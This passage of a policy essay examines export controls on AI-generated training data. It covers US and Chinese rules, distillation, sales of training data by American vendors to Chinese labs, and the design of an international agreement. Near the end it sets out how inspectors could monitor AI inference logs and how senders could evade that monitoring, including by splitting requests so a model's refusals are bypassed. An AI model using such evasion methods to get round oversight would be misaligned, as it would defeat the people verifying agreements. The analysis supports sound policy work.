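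The comparison is legally reasonable, but it understates how fast distillation can be. Reverse engineering a large program is slow, whereas training the s1 student took 7 GPU hours once the answers existed. However, distillation doesn't recover the teacher's weights, design or source code. The student learns some of the same skills by training on the teacher's answers, so it is hard to identify what technology Anthropic would have released.

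Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on any access to the running model. Controls on weights fit existing law best, but ordinary users never receive the weights. He thinks some outputs might count as "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute took a similar view of technical data. This theory avoids the dispute over access, because the user clearly receives the output. It would also apply to a saved file of outputs, but only to the dangerous ones.

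After July, companies had difficulty finding out what the rules were. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that as of mid-October the administration still hadn't released the framework for reviewing advanced models that an executive order of 2 June had called for. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. Exporters of generated data couldn't check whether that system addressed model outputs.

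### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft addition to the country's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 40 proposed entries, 23 of which concern AI. Six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require licences.

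ChinaTalk (2026) notes that in recent years the catalogue had mostly served to list technologies in which China dominates world production, such as the processing of rare earths. The AI entries cover a wide range, including chip design, large computing clusters, software agents and translation for minority languages. None of them lists a training dataset as such. Two concern models that developers have trained on sensitive Chinese data and then offered as a service:

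- For a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, the draft proposes a ban on export.
- For a model trained on "important data", the less sensitive class that already needs an assessment before it leaves the country, it proposes a licence.

A separate entry requires a licence for the core technology of leading models, which includes weights, training checkpoints, source code and training methods. A model counts as leading if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities or measures of use.

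The first test matches the abandoned American threshold, but in October it would have covered no released Chinese model. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk. Four released Chinese models would have met the size test. Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and often build models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, so a count of operations understates these models' abilities.

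Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, explains how the data entries would affect a company that trains a model in China on important data and wants to deliver the weights to a foreign customer. The company would have to check whether the model needs a licence, even if the original data never leaves China. It could therefore comply with the rules on data exports and still break the rules on model exports.

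The Chinese draft therefore goes further than the American rule on bulk personal data, whose examples depend on someone recovering personal records from the model. It controls models trained on core data even if no one can recover records from them.

### The exclusion for small shares

The entry on important data has two exclusions. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, but only if the model also meets these conditions:

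- The data hasn't substantially improved the model's capability for research and development of core technology in the field concerned.
- The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
- The model's outputs don't reproduce the data.

An allowance of 0.1% would be generous on its own. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would permit 10 billion tokens, more than twice the size of DeepSeek's set. The part of the LIMO file used to train its student model, at most 13 million tokens, would be about 0.0001% of the total. The share also depends much on whether officials count tokens, files or training steps, because a developer can train a model on the same small file many times.

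The condition on research capability deals with this problem directly because it depends on what the data did for the model, but it is also the hardest to check. To prove that 0.1% of the data made no substantial difference, a developer would ideally train the model again without it, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. A smaller test would be cheaper, but the LIMO experiments showed that two student models can respond very differently to the same file. In practice, officials would probably have to accept a written explanation.

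Generated data fits awkwardly into this scheme. If an authority designated a generated dataset as important data, a model trained on it could need a licence, regardless of who or what wrote the records. But suppose a model trained on core data writes a million worked solutions, and a developer trains a second model on only those solutions. The entries describe models trained on the data itself, so they may not cover the second model unless officials also classify the solutions as core or important. The American note of 2025 would have handled this case better, because it traced computing power from one model to the next.

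### Registration and exemptions

The list is a draft, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the list has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce first, even if the export began before that date. The requirement covers the sale of a technology to a foreign owner, a licence to use it abroad, and a transfer of control over it to a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

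ChinaTalk found no precedent for an interim register in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that Beijing is gathering information before deciding what to license. The form covers the recipient, the end use, the secrecy grade and details of any export made without a contract. A similar register would suit AI-generated data fairly well, because a government could use it to learn about the trade before defining the data it wants to control.

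The public had until 15 November to comment. On 20 November, the final list had not taken effect, and Akin still described the registration requirement as in force and the scope of the controls as unsettled.

The draft exempts any AI technology that has already entered the public domain, for instance through open-source release or an academic paper. This exemption matters a great deal in China, where most leading developers publish their weights, and it gives them a reason to release large models before the list becomes final. Publishing a restricted model after that date might need permission, although the ministry has mentioned "automatic authorization" for open-source releases. It has offered no such authorization for banned models, so a developer apparently couldn't exempt a model trained on core data by publishing it.

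Foreign customers may also use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without an export licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that these customers receive results but not the weights or the means to run the model independently. Delivering the weights counts as an export, even if the Chinese company keeps all the intellectual property. Installing the model on the company's own servers abroad also counts as an export, though the ministry has suggested automatic authorisation in that case too.

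Lightweight versions that run on a phone or personal computer are also outside the controls. The ministry hasn't fully defined "lightweight", and the law firm warns companies not to rely on the label alone. The uncertainty matters because some lightweight models are distilled from larger ones. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, for example, can run on an ordinary laptop.

### Control that follows data into a model

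| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under control | 10^26 training operations | Its name | Sensitive training data, or its scale or ranking |
| Effect of training data | Generated data could raise the count | None | Core data means a ban, important data a licence |
| Open weights | Exempt | Not relevant, as both models were closed | Exempt once public |
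| Use through an API | No new limits | Barred for all foreigners | Exempt for restricted models |
| Status in November 2026 | Not enforced | Lifted | Draft, with registration in force |

A rule based on computing power requires only a number, which developers can calculate from their own records. But that number doesn't reflect what a model learned, so the rule treats a translation model and a model that designs pathogens alike if their training used the same number of operations. A rule based on data can restrict only the pathogen model, even if it is small. However, officials must then decide which data is sensitive, and Chinese authorities have been slow to decide what counts as "important data".

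It also requires them to find out what a model learned from, and a developer could leave an awkward dataset out of its records. Testers can't reliably detect a small unmarked dataset in a large model. However, the developers are in China, so Chinese officials can inspect their servers and question their staff before the weights leave the country. No American agency could do the same to a Chinese laboratory suspected of training on an American dataset.

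### A dataset controlled because of its author

The reverse of the Chinese approach would be to control a dataset because of the model that generated it. A government could name a few models, as the Commerce Department did in June, and require a licence to export any unpublished training set they had generated. It could also borrow from 4E091 and lift the requirement once an open model was equally capable.

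This would let officials assess perhaps a dozen models a year instead of judging the contents of millions of files. The expiry would suit data that soon goes out of date. The rule would still have to be limited to data meant for training.

Mixed datasets are harder to regulate because a rule has to set a minimum share of model output. The American threshold of 10% is high enough to evade. A sender could hide a thousand excellent traces in a file of 11,000 examples, where they would make up about 9%, and tell the recipient which ones to keep. The Chinese threshold of 0.1% is so low that a collection of ordinary web pages would need a licence if more than one page in a thousand came from a named model. Many collections probably exceed that level already, and their owners have no way of knowing.

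A model has one developer, who knows or can find out most of what went into it, but a dataset may have passed through several vendors, each of whom selected, merged and rewrote records from different sources. The first company in the chain could comply with a rule based on which model wrote the data by checking its own logs. Its customers could comply if the contract specified the model. A buyer two or three sales later would have only the seller's claim and perhaps the remains of a watermark.

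Export controls on a model could also cover data one or two steps removed from it. That would include the unpublished rollouts that a leading laboratory holds, since the laboratory would be the exporter, but it would do little about data that outsiders collect by querying the model.

### Answers obtained through an interface

Both governments left API access open. In the January 2025 rule, BIS expressly imposed no new restrictions on APIs, so that people around the world could benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. The Chinese ministry exempts API access to restricted models, presumably because Chinese companies want foreign customers, but it has not clearly extended the exemption to models trained on core data.

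Under either approach, a foreign laboratory barred from receiving a model's weights could still question the model, save the answers and train its own model on them. The new model would gain some of the original's ability even though the weights never left the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that a Chinese provider must still check any controlled technical material it supplies alongside the service, but a worked solution to a mathematics problem would hardly count as such material.

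The June order did close this route for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it also shut out American customers. If identity checks were reliable, a government could instead bar only certain foreign users, though they might then buy access through an intermediary. Limiting the number of answers would be less disruptive, but a training set the size of s1 contains only about 8 million tokens, as many as a company with a thousand employees would use if each asked for one long answer.

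## The trade in training data between American vendors and Chinese laboratories

American companies sell Chinese laboratories a lot of ready-made training data, so the laboratories don't have to collect it all from American models one answer at a time. The best-known vendors, Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, hire experts and build software to produce training data for customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they also have Chinese customers. Hardly any American law limits what they may sell, apart from the bulk data rule, which covers personal records.

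### An estimated $500 million a year

In August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary from Forbes's Bosnian edition, names Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. The total is a rough estimate. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on what Tencent and ByteDance executives thought the market was worth.

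The figures for individual companies are probably more reliable, but they account for less than a fifth of that total. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese laboratories at $50 million or more, which ChinaTalk says is half the company's business. Chinese customers provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. Mercor's annualized revenue was by then $2 billion, so its Chinese sales would come to about $40 million a year. If the estimated total is right, Surge, Turing and smaller vendors must be selling the other $410 million. Surge and AfterQuery told Forbes that they don't disclose their customers, and Mercor declined to comment.

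Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers. He cites two people who know of the plan. In November 2026, ChinaTalk counted at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese laboratories. It also obtained data showing that Mercor had sold products for training software agents to Alibaba.

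### Simulated workplaces and expert answers

Much of what the vendors sell is for reinforcement learning. A laboratory that wants its model to make better slides can buy an environment, a simulated workplace where the model practises. As ChinaTalk describes it, a vendor might have its programmers write a working copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a rubric for grading slides. The buyer's model then practises in the copy and is rewarded according to the rubric.

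Environments for programming depend more on finding the right material. A vendor buys a company's code with its history of bugs and fixes, reintroduces one of the bugs, and tests whether the model can fix it. Mercor has been looking for failed startups that will sell their code, emails, chat messages and recordings of video meetings. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports offers of up to several hundred thousand dollars.

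This work is expensive. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a good copy of a workplace chat program costs around $300,000. For one set of tests, Mercor had 256 professionals, including former bankers and corporate lawyers, spend five to ten days each building simulated firms with internal files and working software.

The products differ in how much of their content a model wrote:

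| Product | Who or what makes it | Text written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert answers and rubrics | Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other contractors | None, if the contractors do the work themselves |
| Company records | Staff of the company that sold them | Usually little |
| Reasoning traces and rollouts | A model, often with experts or software checking the results | Most of it |
| Environments | Programmers and experts, often with help from models | Varies, and the buyer's own model writes the rollouts later |

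An environment may contain no AI-generated data when it leaves the United States, but it can then be used to produce as many rollouts as the buyer's chips allow. A rule that covered only AI-generated data would not apply to the export of such an environment.

Many products mix human-written and model-written data. Dagher points out that vendors now use leading AI models to write data and to judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor's chief executive has confirmed spending more on tokens than on employees. This doesn't show that models write most of Mercor's data. The comparison probably leaves out contractors, who receive about two-thirds of its revenue according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Some of the tokens also pay for grading, which may add no text to the finished product.

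A buyer can tell very little from the file about whether a person or a model wrote the data. If a laboratory pays for a lawyer's analysis of a contract, the lawyer may have written it, corrected a model's draft or pasted in a chatbot's answer. A border official who opened the file would know even less, because the buyer at least has the vendor's description. A watermark might reveal some of Claude's text, but it wouldn't show how much a person had contributed. The vendor's timesheets and its bills for model use would be much better evidence. Since a vendor could label almost any mix of human and model work as human-made, a rule on these sales would work better if it ignored who or what wrote the data.

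### Why buyers want data that others have used

Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. An environment can contain bugs, or its rubric can reward the wrong behaviour, and the buyer may find out only after an expensive training run. Buying a proven environment saves only the rollouts that would have been wasted on bad ones, because the buyer still has to generate its own rollouts in a good environment. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories save a lot of computing this way, because rollouts take up so much of reinforcement learning, but nobody seems to have measured how many rollouts they avoid.

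American laboratories can buy exclusive rights to a product for four or five times the ordinary price, so exclusive rights to a $300,000 environment would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. The vendor's staff can still use what they learned to build something similar for another customer. Surge advertises on its website that the experts behind its work for leading laboratories also build its other environments.

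Without an exclusive contract, vendors have every reason to sell widely and quickly, because another copy costs them almost nothing and the data loses value as models improve. This loss of value gives a licensing agency more power than it may want. If the agency took six months to approve a sale, the data could be nearly worthless by the time the customer received it, even if the agency never refused a sale.

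It is uncertain how much these purchases have helped Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Dagher, believes that Surge's environments "played a huge part" in the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. The effect of the purchases is hard to separate from that of the other training data Chinese laboratories use. Their other sources include large-scale distillation through commercial interfaces, which US agencies described in a September 2026 advisory and which OpenAI accused Moonshot of, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

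The subject of a product probably matters more than the size of the trade. Training a model to make better slides is harmless, but ChinaTalk warns that programming environments can also make a model better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that biology environments could help design weapons. Roko's Basilisk mentions that Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. An agency worried about proliferation would want to see such a request before a vendor filled it, but could ignore most orders for finance data.

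### The accusation against Mercor

In December 2026, founders of micro1 and Scale AI, two of Mercor's rivals, attacked the company over its Chinese sales. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, retells Forbes's report of the quarrel, in which Mercor was accused of selling Chinese customers data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they account for less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

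The share doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier 2%, which covered a single quarter. The accusers also have something to gain. Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*, a profile of micro1's founder, lists Mercor among his competitors and describes micro1 as a very similar business, with experts who write examples and a sideline in company records.

"Data from OpenAI and Anthropic" could mean several things, each requiring different evidence. If Mercor had resold datasets that it made for those laboratories, an investigator could compare the files and read the contracts. The sale might be legal if the original customer hadn't paid for exclusive rights. If Mercor had sold answers written by the laboratories' models, that would be distillation through a middleman, and a watermark might help prove it in Claude's case. If Mercor had only used its experience to build new products, there might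 be no copied text to find and no contract that forbade it. The rivals' statements don't establish that any of these happened.

Contractors had made a related claim in lawsuits earlier in the year, alleging that Mercor trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Mercor called the lawsuits' claims speculative and promised to refute them in court.

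### Hard drives on a flight to Malaysia

Training data also crosses borders without a sale. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China.

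Some retellings put the load at 4.8 petabytes, apparently by assuming that each of the 60 drives held 80 terabytes. That can't be right, because the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes. A total of 80 terabytes works out to about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary amount.

Flying made sense for 80 terabytes, which would take about 74 days to send over the 100 Mbit/s connection in the earlier example. A customs officer also had at least a chance of noticing the suitcases. They held some 3,000 times as much data as a corpus of 800,000 reasoning traces, which would take 34 minutes to send over the same connection, so a laboratory that wanted to train on generated text in Malaysia wouldn't need to send anyone.

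### The theft from Mercor

On 30 March 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the data supposedly included source code, candidates' personal details and video interviews with experts, and that the asking price was $1 million for non-exclusive use. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time. If the files included the training data from even a few projects, the asking price was far less than that data had cost to make.

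Mercor confirmed that attackers had reached it through LiteLLM, an open-source program it used. TechCrunch reporters saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes as including material from workplace chats and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Because video takes up so much space, the 4-terabyte total shows little about how much training data the thieves got. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to obtain such data but offers no evidence that any bought these files.

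Meta stopped working with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the theft had exposed how it trains its models, and the work was still on hold in July. Losing such a large customer is a strong incentive to improve security, though Mercor's growth may have made the loss less damaging. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports the $2 billion revenue rate only three months after the breach, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes talks that would double the company's valuation.

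A vendor can also unknowingly hire foreign operatives. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa?*, citing Forbes, recounts former employees' claims that North Korean operatives used stolen identities to get contract work at Mercor. Some worked on projects for Anthropic and other American laboratories, where they could see what kinds of training data those companies collected. A rule requiring vendors to check their customers would not have caught these operatives, because they were workers.

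### Proposals to restrict sales

Dagher would extend the Justice Department's bulk data rule to training data. Because the present rule covers only data about people, the president would first have to sign a new order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law that allows him to restrict foreign dealings in a declared emergency. The Justice Department would then write a rule with these parts:

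- a list of products and services, from expert-written reasoning traces to environments
- a list of Chinese developers to which nobody could sell them
- a duty to find out who owns any other customer and what the customer will train, with liability for ignoring obvious warning signs
- an exception for datasets and environments open to the general public

Dagher's main argument for enforcement is that a vendor has only a handful of well-known customers, unlike an AI company with millions of users. He adds that under an existing programme, people who report violations of the emergency law receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and that the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might come forward. But Futurism reports that Mercor does not tell its experts whose models they are training, so the people able to report an illegal sale would mostly be the far fewer who handle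 contracts and accounts.

The proposal also faces a legal difficulty because the Berman Amendment to IEEPA prevents the president from using the law to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Dagher would avoid this by regulating data as a service that a vendor designs to a customer's specification. This works well for a custom environment, but it is less convincing for the off-the-shelf datasets that Forbes found among the Chinese contracts, because the vendor makes these once and sells the same file to several buyers, much as a publisher does. Dagher's exception wouldn't cover these datasets because they aren't open to the general public, so a court would have to decide whether they are a service or a publication.

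Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants vendors to choose between federal contracts and Chinese customers. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him objecting to vendors that help any company the Pentagon has designated as a Chinese military company. Tencent has been on that list since 2025 and disputes the designation. The government could impose McCaul's condition through its own purchasing, without having to define training data.

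The condition would influence a vendor only if the contracts were worth more to it than its Chinese business. Surge's Army and Air Force contracts were small, according to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网. AfterQuery would have to give up roughly half its revenue. Mercor would find the choice easier because only 1% or 2% of its revenue is at stake, though the choice may become harder once it has an office in Asia.

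Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, proposes milder measures. It wants federal contractors on sensitive AI work to disclose when they also help strategically important Chinese companies. It also asks Congress and the administration to consider targeted limits on advanced proprietary products, but not on public research, ordinary business information or open academic datasets. Disclosure would probably be the best first step, since the government currently depends on journalists' estimates of the size of the trade.

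### Other suppliers and Chinese objections

Opponents of restrictions worry about lost sales and about which companies would benefit. Forbes BiH reports the view that limits on data sales could slow AI development worldwide and strengthen the few largest American companies. It seems plausible that the largest data vendors would benefit, because a small vendor with many Chinese customers would suffer most, while the largest could absorb the loss and hire the small vendor's staff.

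A ban would also achieve less if Chinese laboratories could buy data elsewhere. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that the Australian company Appen labels data for Chinese developers. ARI (2025), a paper on the risks of data labelling, predicts that Indian companies will meet growing demand for specialised datasets. It also describes Sapien, which was founded in Canada and has its headquarters in San Francisco, but employs many of its labellers in China, where the government helps the industry with cheap loans and offices. An American rule could easily cover Sapien's headquarters, but it could less easily stop the company's Chinese staff from doing similar work for a local employer.

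China has data companies of its own, but they don't yet seem to match the American ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. According to a summary of his account by bayesiansapien (2026), the laboratories tend to build environments themselves because the data on sale locally is poor. A ban would therefore hurt the laboratories at first, and Dagher is probably right that it would force them to spend scarce computing power and labour on replacements. It would also give Chinese investors, who are already trying to set up cheaper local vendors, a market with no American competition.

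Beijing objects to restrictions in principle. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the two countries complement each other because American companies are strong in expert work and Chinese companies in cheap, large-scale labelling. It warns that customers elsewhere will stop trusting American companies that might have to drop them for political reasons. This warning deserves some weight, since the same vendors hope to sell across Asia. But China may be preparing similar limits. Dagher cites a report that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about restricting the transfer of their key training data abroad.

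### What a regulator could reach

The commercial trade is much easier to regulate than the files. Dagher cites one industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. If nine vendors sell to six large laboratories, there are at most 54 seller-buyer pairs to watch, and an agency could identify them by asking the vendors. A vendor that wants to raise money or go public has to show its accounts to investors, so it can't easily hide $50 million of revenue from China.

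Contracts would also give an agency evidence that it could never get from the data. An order usually has to describe what the model should learn, because the vendor can't build an environment without knowing that. The agency could therefore distinguish an order for training a model to make slides from one for training it to find security flaws before the vendor had produced any files. It could then use payment and delivery records to check whether a refused customer got the product anyway.

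A rule would be weakest against sales through foreign branches and resellers. It would have to cover sales from a vendor's overseas offices, or Mercor could serve its Chinese customers from the office it plans to open in Asia. Resale through a third country would be as hard to detect as it is under the bulk data rule.

Regulating vendors would not stop generated data from changing hands without them. A laboratory can generate its own traces with an open model, an employee can email a small file, and a government can give data to a partner abroad. Vendor regulation could slow a commercial rival by removing its most convenient source of tested environments and expert work. It would contribute much less to an agreement that depends on stopping every transfer, because the people most determined to break the agreement wouldn't buy from a vendor such as Mercor under their own names.

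## How an international agreement could handle generated data

A government can punish a vendor that breaks its export rules, but national law does little about a government that sends the data itself, so an international agreement would have to cover that case. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 has no article on datasets crossing borders, but it includes many of the mechanisms such an article would need.

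Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to report all the code and training data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Nobody could train older models further with more than 10^23 operations. The draft also restricts research into better methods of building leading models, including "data generation." It could therefore prohibit a new technique for generating training data without restricting the movement of data generated with existing techniques.

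Negotiators could close this gap in four ways, which differ in what they need, what they catch and what they cost:

| Design | What it needs | What it would catch | Cost in secrecy | Cost to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License datasets | A shared list and willing national agencies | Open sales by companies | Low, as exporters show files to their own government | High if the list is broad |
| Count the computing power that wrote the data | Honest records | Very large generation projects | Low, as inspectors mostly need numbers | Low |
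| Watch inference data centres | Equipment at every large site | Careless bulk generation | Very high, as users' conversations pass through | High if it limits service |
| Check training runs | Access to training data and weights | Undeclared data in large runs, some of the time | High for developers | Low, as files can move freely |

### A shared list and national licences

States could agree on a list of controlled datasets, write it into their own laws and require export licenses, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for other technology. Licensing agencies could follow the draft's rules on chips, normally approving transfers to other members and refusing transfers to anybody outside. A German university could then send reasoning traces to a Japanese one with little delay, provided both countries had joined.

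A list of datasets would go out of date faster than most lists. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Extending this power to a list of datasets would let officials respond to a newly dangerous kind of file within days.

For the most dangerous subjects, the agreement could do without a list. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it, until officials release it. Scher and colleagues cite this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research. It would suit data on pathogens or nuclear weapons well, since a model can write a new file in minutes that no official has seen. The doctrine's constitutionality is still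 unsettled in the United States. The government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule.

The serious weakness is that each state would police its own exports. If a government generates data for a partner abroad, its own ministry issues the licences, so other members will see nothing in the licence records. A shared control list would still help, because without one the transfer breaks no rule, and a member that learned of it from a defector could not accuse the sender of a violation.

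Exporters would disclose few secrets, because a national agency could read the file and pass on only a description and a digital fingerprint. The effect on trade depends almost entirely on how broad the list is.

### Counting generation as training

The European Union already counts some of the computing power that goes into generated data. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations in total, which brings extra duties such as risk assessments and incident reports. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what belongs in the total:

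- The developer includes the operations that wrote any unpublished synthetic data, even data it threw away. If a model wrote 100 answers and the developer kept ten, all 100 count.
- Synthetic data that anyone can obtain doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell from other public data.
- The training of a teacher model doesn't count when a developer distils a student from it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). But the count only determines which duties apply to a model and doesn't stop anyone from sending a dataset to another country.

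An agreement could borrow the method and treat the writing of training data as part of a training run. DeepSeek's dataset shows how little this would change. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes, and DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token:

- Writing the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept: 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion = 3.2 × 10^20
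- The same if DeepSeek discarded three answers out of four: 1.3 × 10^21
- Training the student with 70 billion weights: 4 to 5 × 10^21
- Total: about 6 × 10^21

The total is still below the 10^22 threshold at which inspectors would get involved. If only the sender's count applied, R1 could generate about 135 billion tokens before reaching that threshold, or about twenty times the 6.4 billion tokens in the illustrative corpus.

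Counting only the operations used to generate the data would catch almost nothing. An agreement could also count the operations used to train the teacher, as the American rule of January 2025 did for closed models, but that would catch nearly everything. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If a closed model took as many, every student trained on its unpublished answers would start at four times the limit for banned runs. Even a hospital could not distill a small model to draft appointment letters. A minimum share of the training, like the American 10%, would exempt the hospital only if it used very little of the teacher's text, and would also exempt the small, carefully chosen datasets.

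Counts of operations are also less precise than they look. DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU hours could have supplied up to 1.8 × 10^22 operations if the chips had run at full speed, which they rarely do when generating text. An inspector with only the chip hours would have to guess how heavily the chips were used. The European Commission accepts estimates based on either chip time or the model's design, with an error of up to 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests checking one estimate against the other. It also warns that synthetic data and other uses of inference have weakened the link between a model's training operations and its ability. It therefore suggests using such counts only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, which wouldn't include a small student model trained on excellent data.

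### Watching what leaves an inference data centre

Inspectors could instead try to notice a corpus on its way out of the building where a model wrote it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each writing 1,000 tokens a second for all its users together:

- 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million tokens a second
- 10 million × 86,400 seconds = 864 billion tokens a day
- 6.4 billion ÷ 10 million = 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes, for the illustrative corpus
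- 6.4 billion ÷ 864 billion = 0.7% of the day's output

The rate of 1,000 tokens a second per chip is an assumption, since actual rates vary a lot with the model and the number of users sharing a chip. DeepSeek's figures imply about 240 for the answers it kept, and counting the discarded ones would raise that, so 1,000 is plausible.

Volume alone can't separate the corpus from ordinary service. Demand for a popular chatbot probably varies by more than 0.7% from day to day, and a sender could spread the work over a month, so that it made up about 0.025% of each day's output. A tighter limit on traffic wouldn't help, because any limit low enough to hold back the corpus would cut off customers first. As plain text, the data centre's entire output would fit through a connection of about 320 Mbit/s, only three times as fast as the office line in the earlier example.

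An inspector could learn more from logs, which could record how many answers each account requested, how often it repeated a prompt and where the answers went. Someone making a training set often requests several answers to the same problem; Guha and colleagues requested up to sixteen. They may also send thousands of unrelated problems in one fixed format, never ask a follow-up question and save every reasoning trace. But a company testing a model before buying it behaves in much the same way, and some services ask a model the same question many times and return the most common answer. A sender who knew what inspectors were looking for could also avoid these patterns by asking each question once, varying the wording and using a few hundred accounts.

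All this depends on the logs being accurate and complete. A government that runs the data centre could have its own staff generate the corpus and leave it out of the logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices, vetted by both sides, that copy the traffic between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of requests to see whether the declared model gives the same answers. A model's answers can vary even with the same settings, so the operator would have to control the sources of randomness. Even a perfect log would show only that a certain prompt produced a certain text, not whether somebody later trained a model on it.

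The loss of privacy would be enormous, because the same logs hold medical questions, business plans and drafts of government papers. Software in a sealed machine could protect some of that privacy by reading the logs and reporting only suspicious accounts, but a rival state would have to trust that the machine reported nothing else. Scher and Thiergart mention classifiers of this kind, modelled on the filters that AI companies use against misuse. They consider it difficult to monitor all of a model's use, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Their more promising suggestion is to secure the weights inside one data centre and monitor it closely. This could work for a closed model, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can run elsewhere.

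They also propose training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. A model might refuse a request to write a corpus for a secret weapons laboratory, but it would more likely receive one geometry problem at a time, with nothing to indicate where the solution was going.

People can also carry files out of a building. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside certain factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a missile. To stop generated data, they would have to search people for memory sticks. They would also be at the wrong buildings if the sender used a small cluster. At the assumed rate, sixteen chips would generate the whole corpus in under five days, and the draft agreement does not regulate clusters of that size.

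### Checking the data that developers declare

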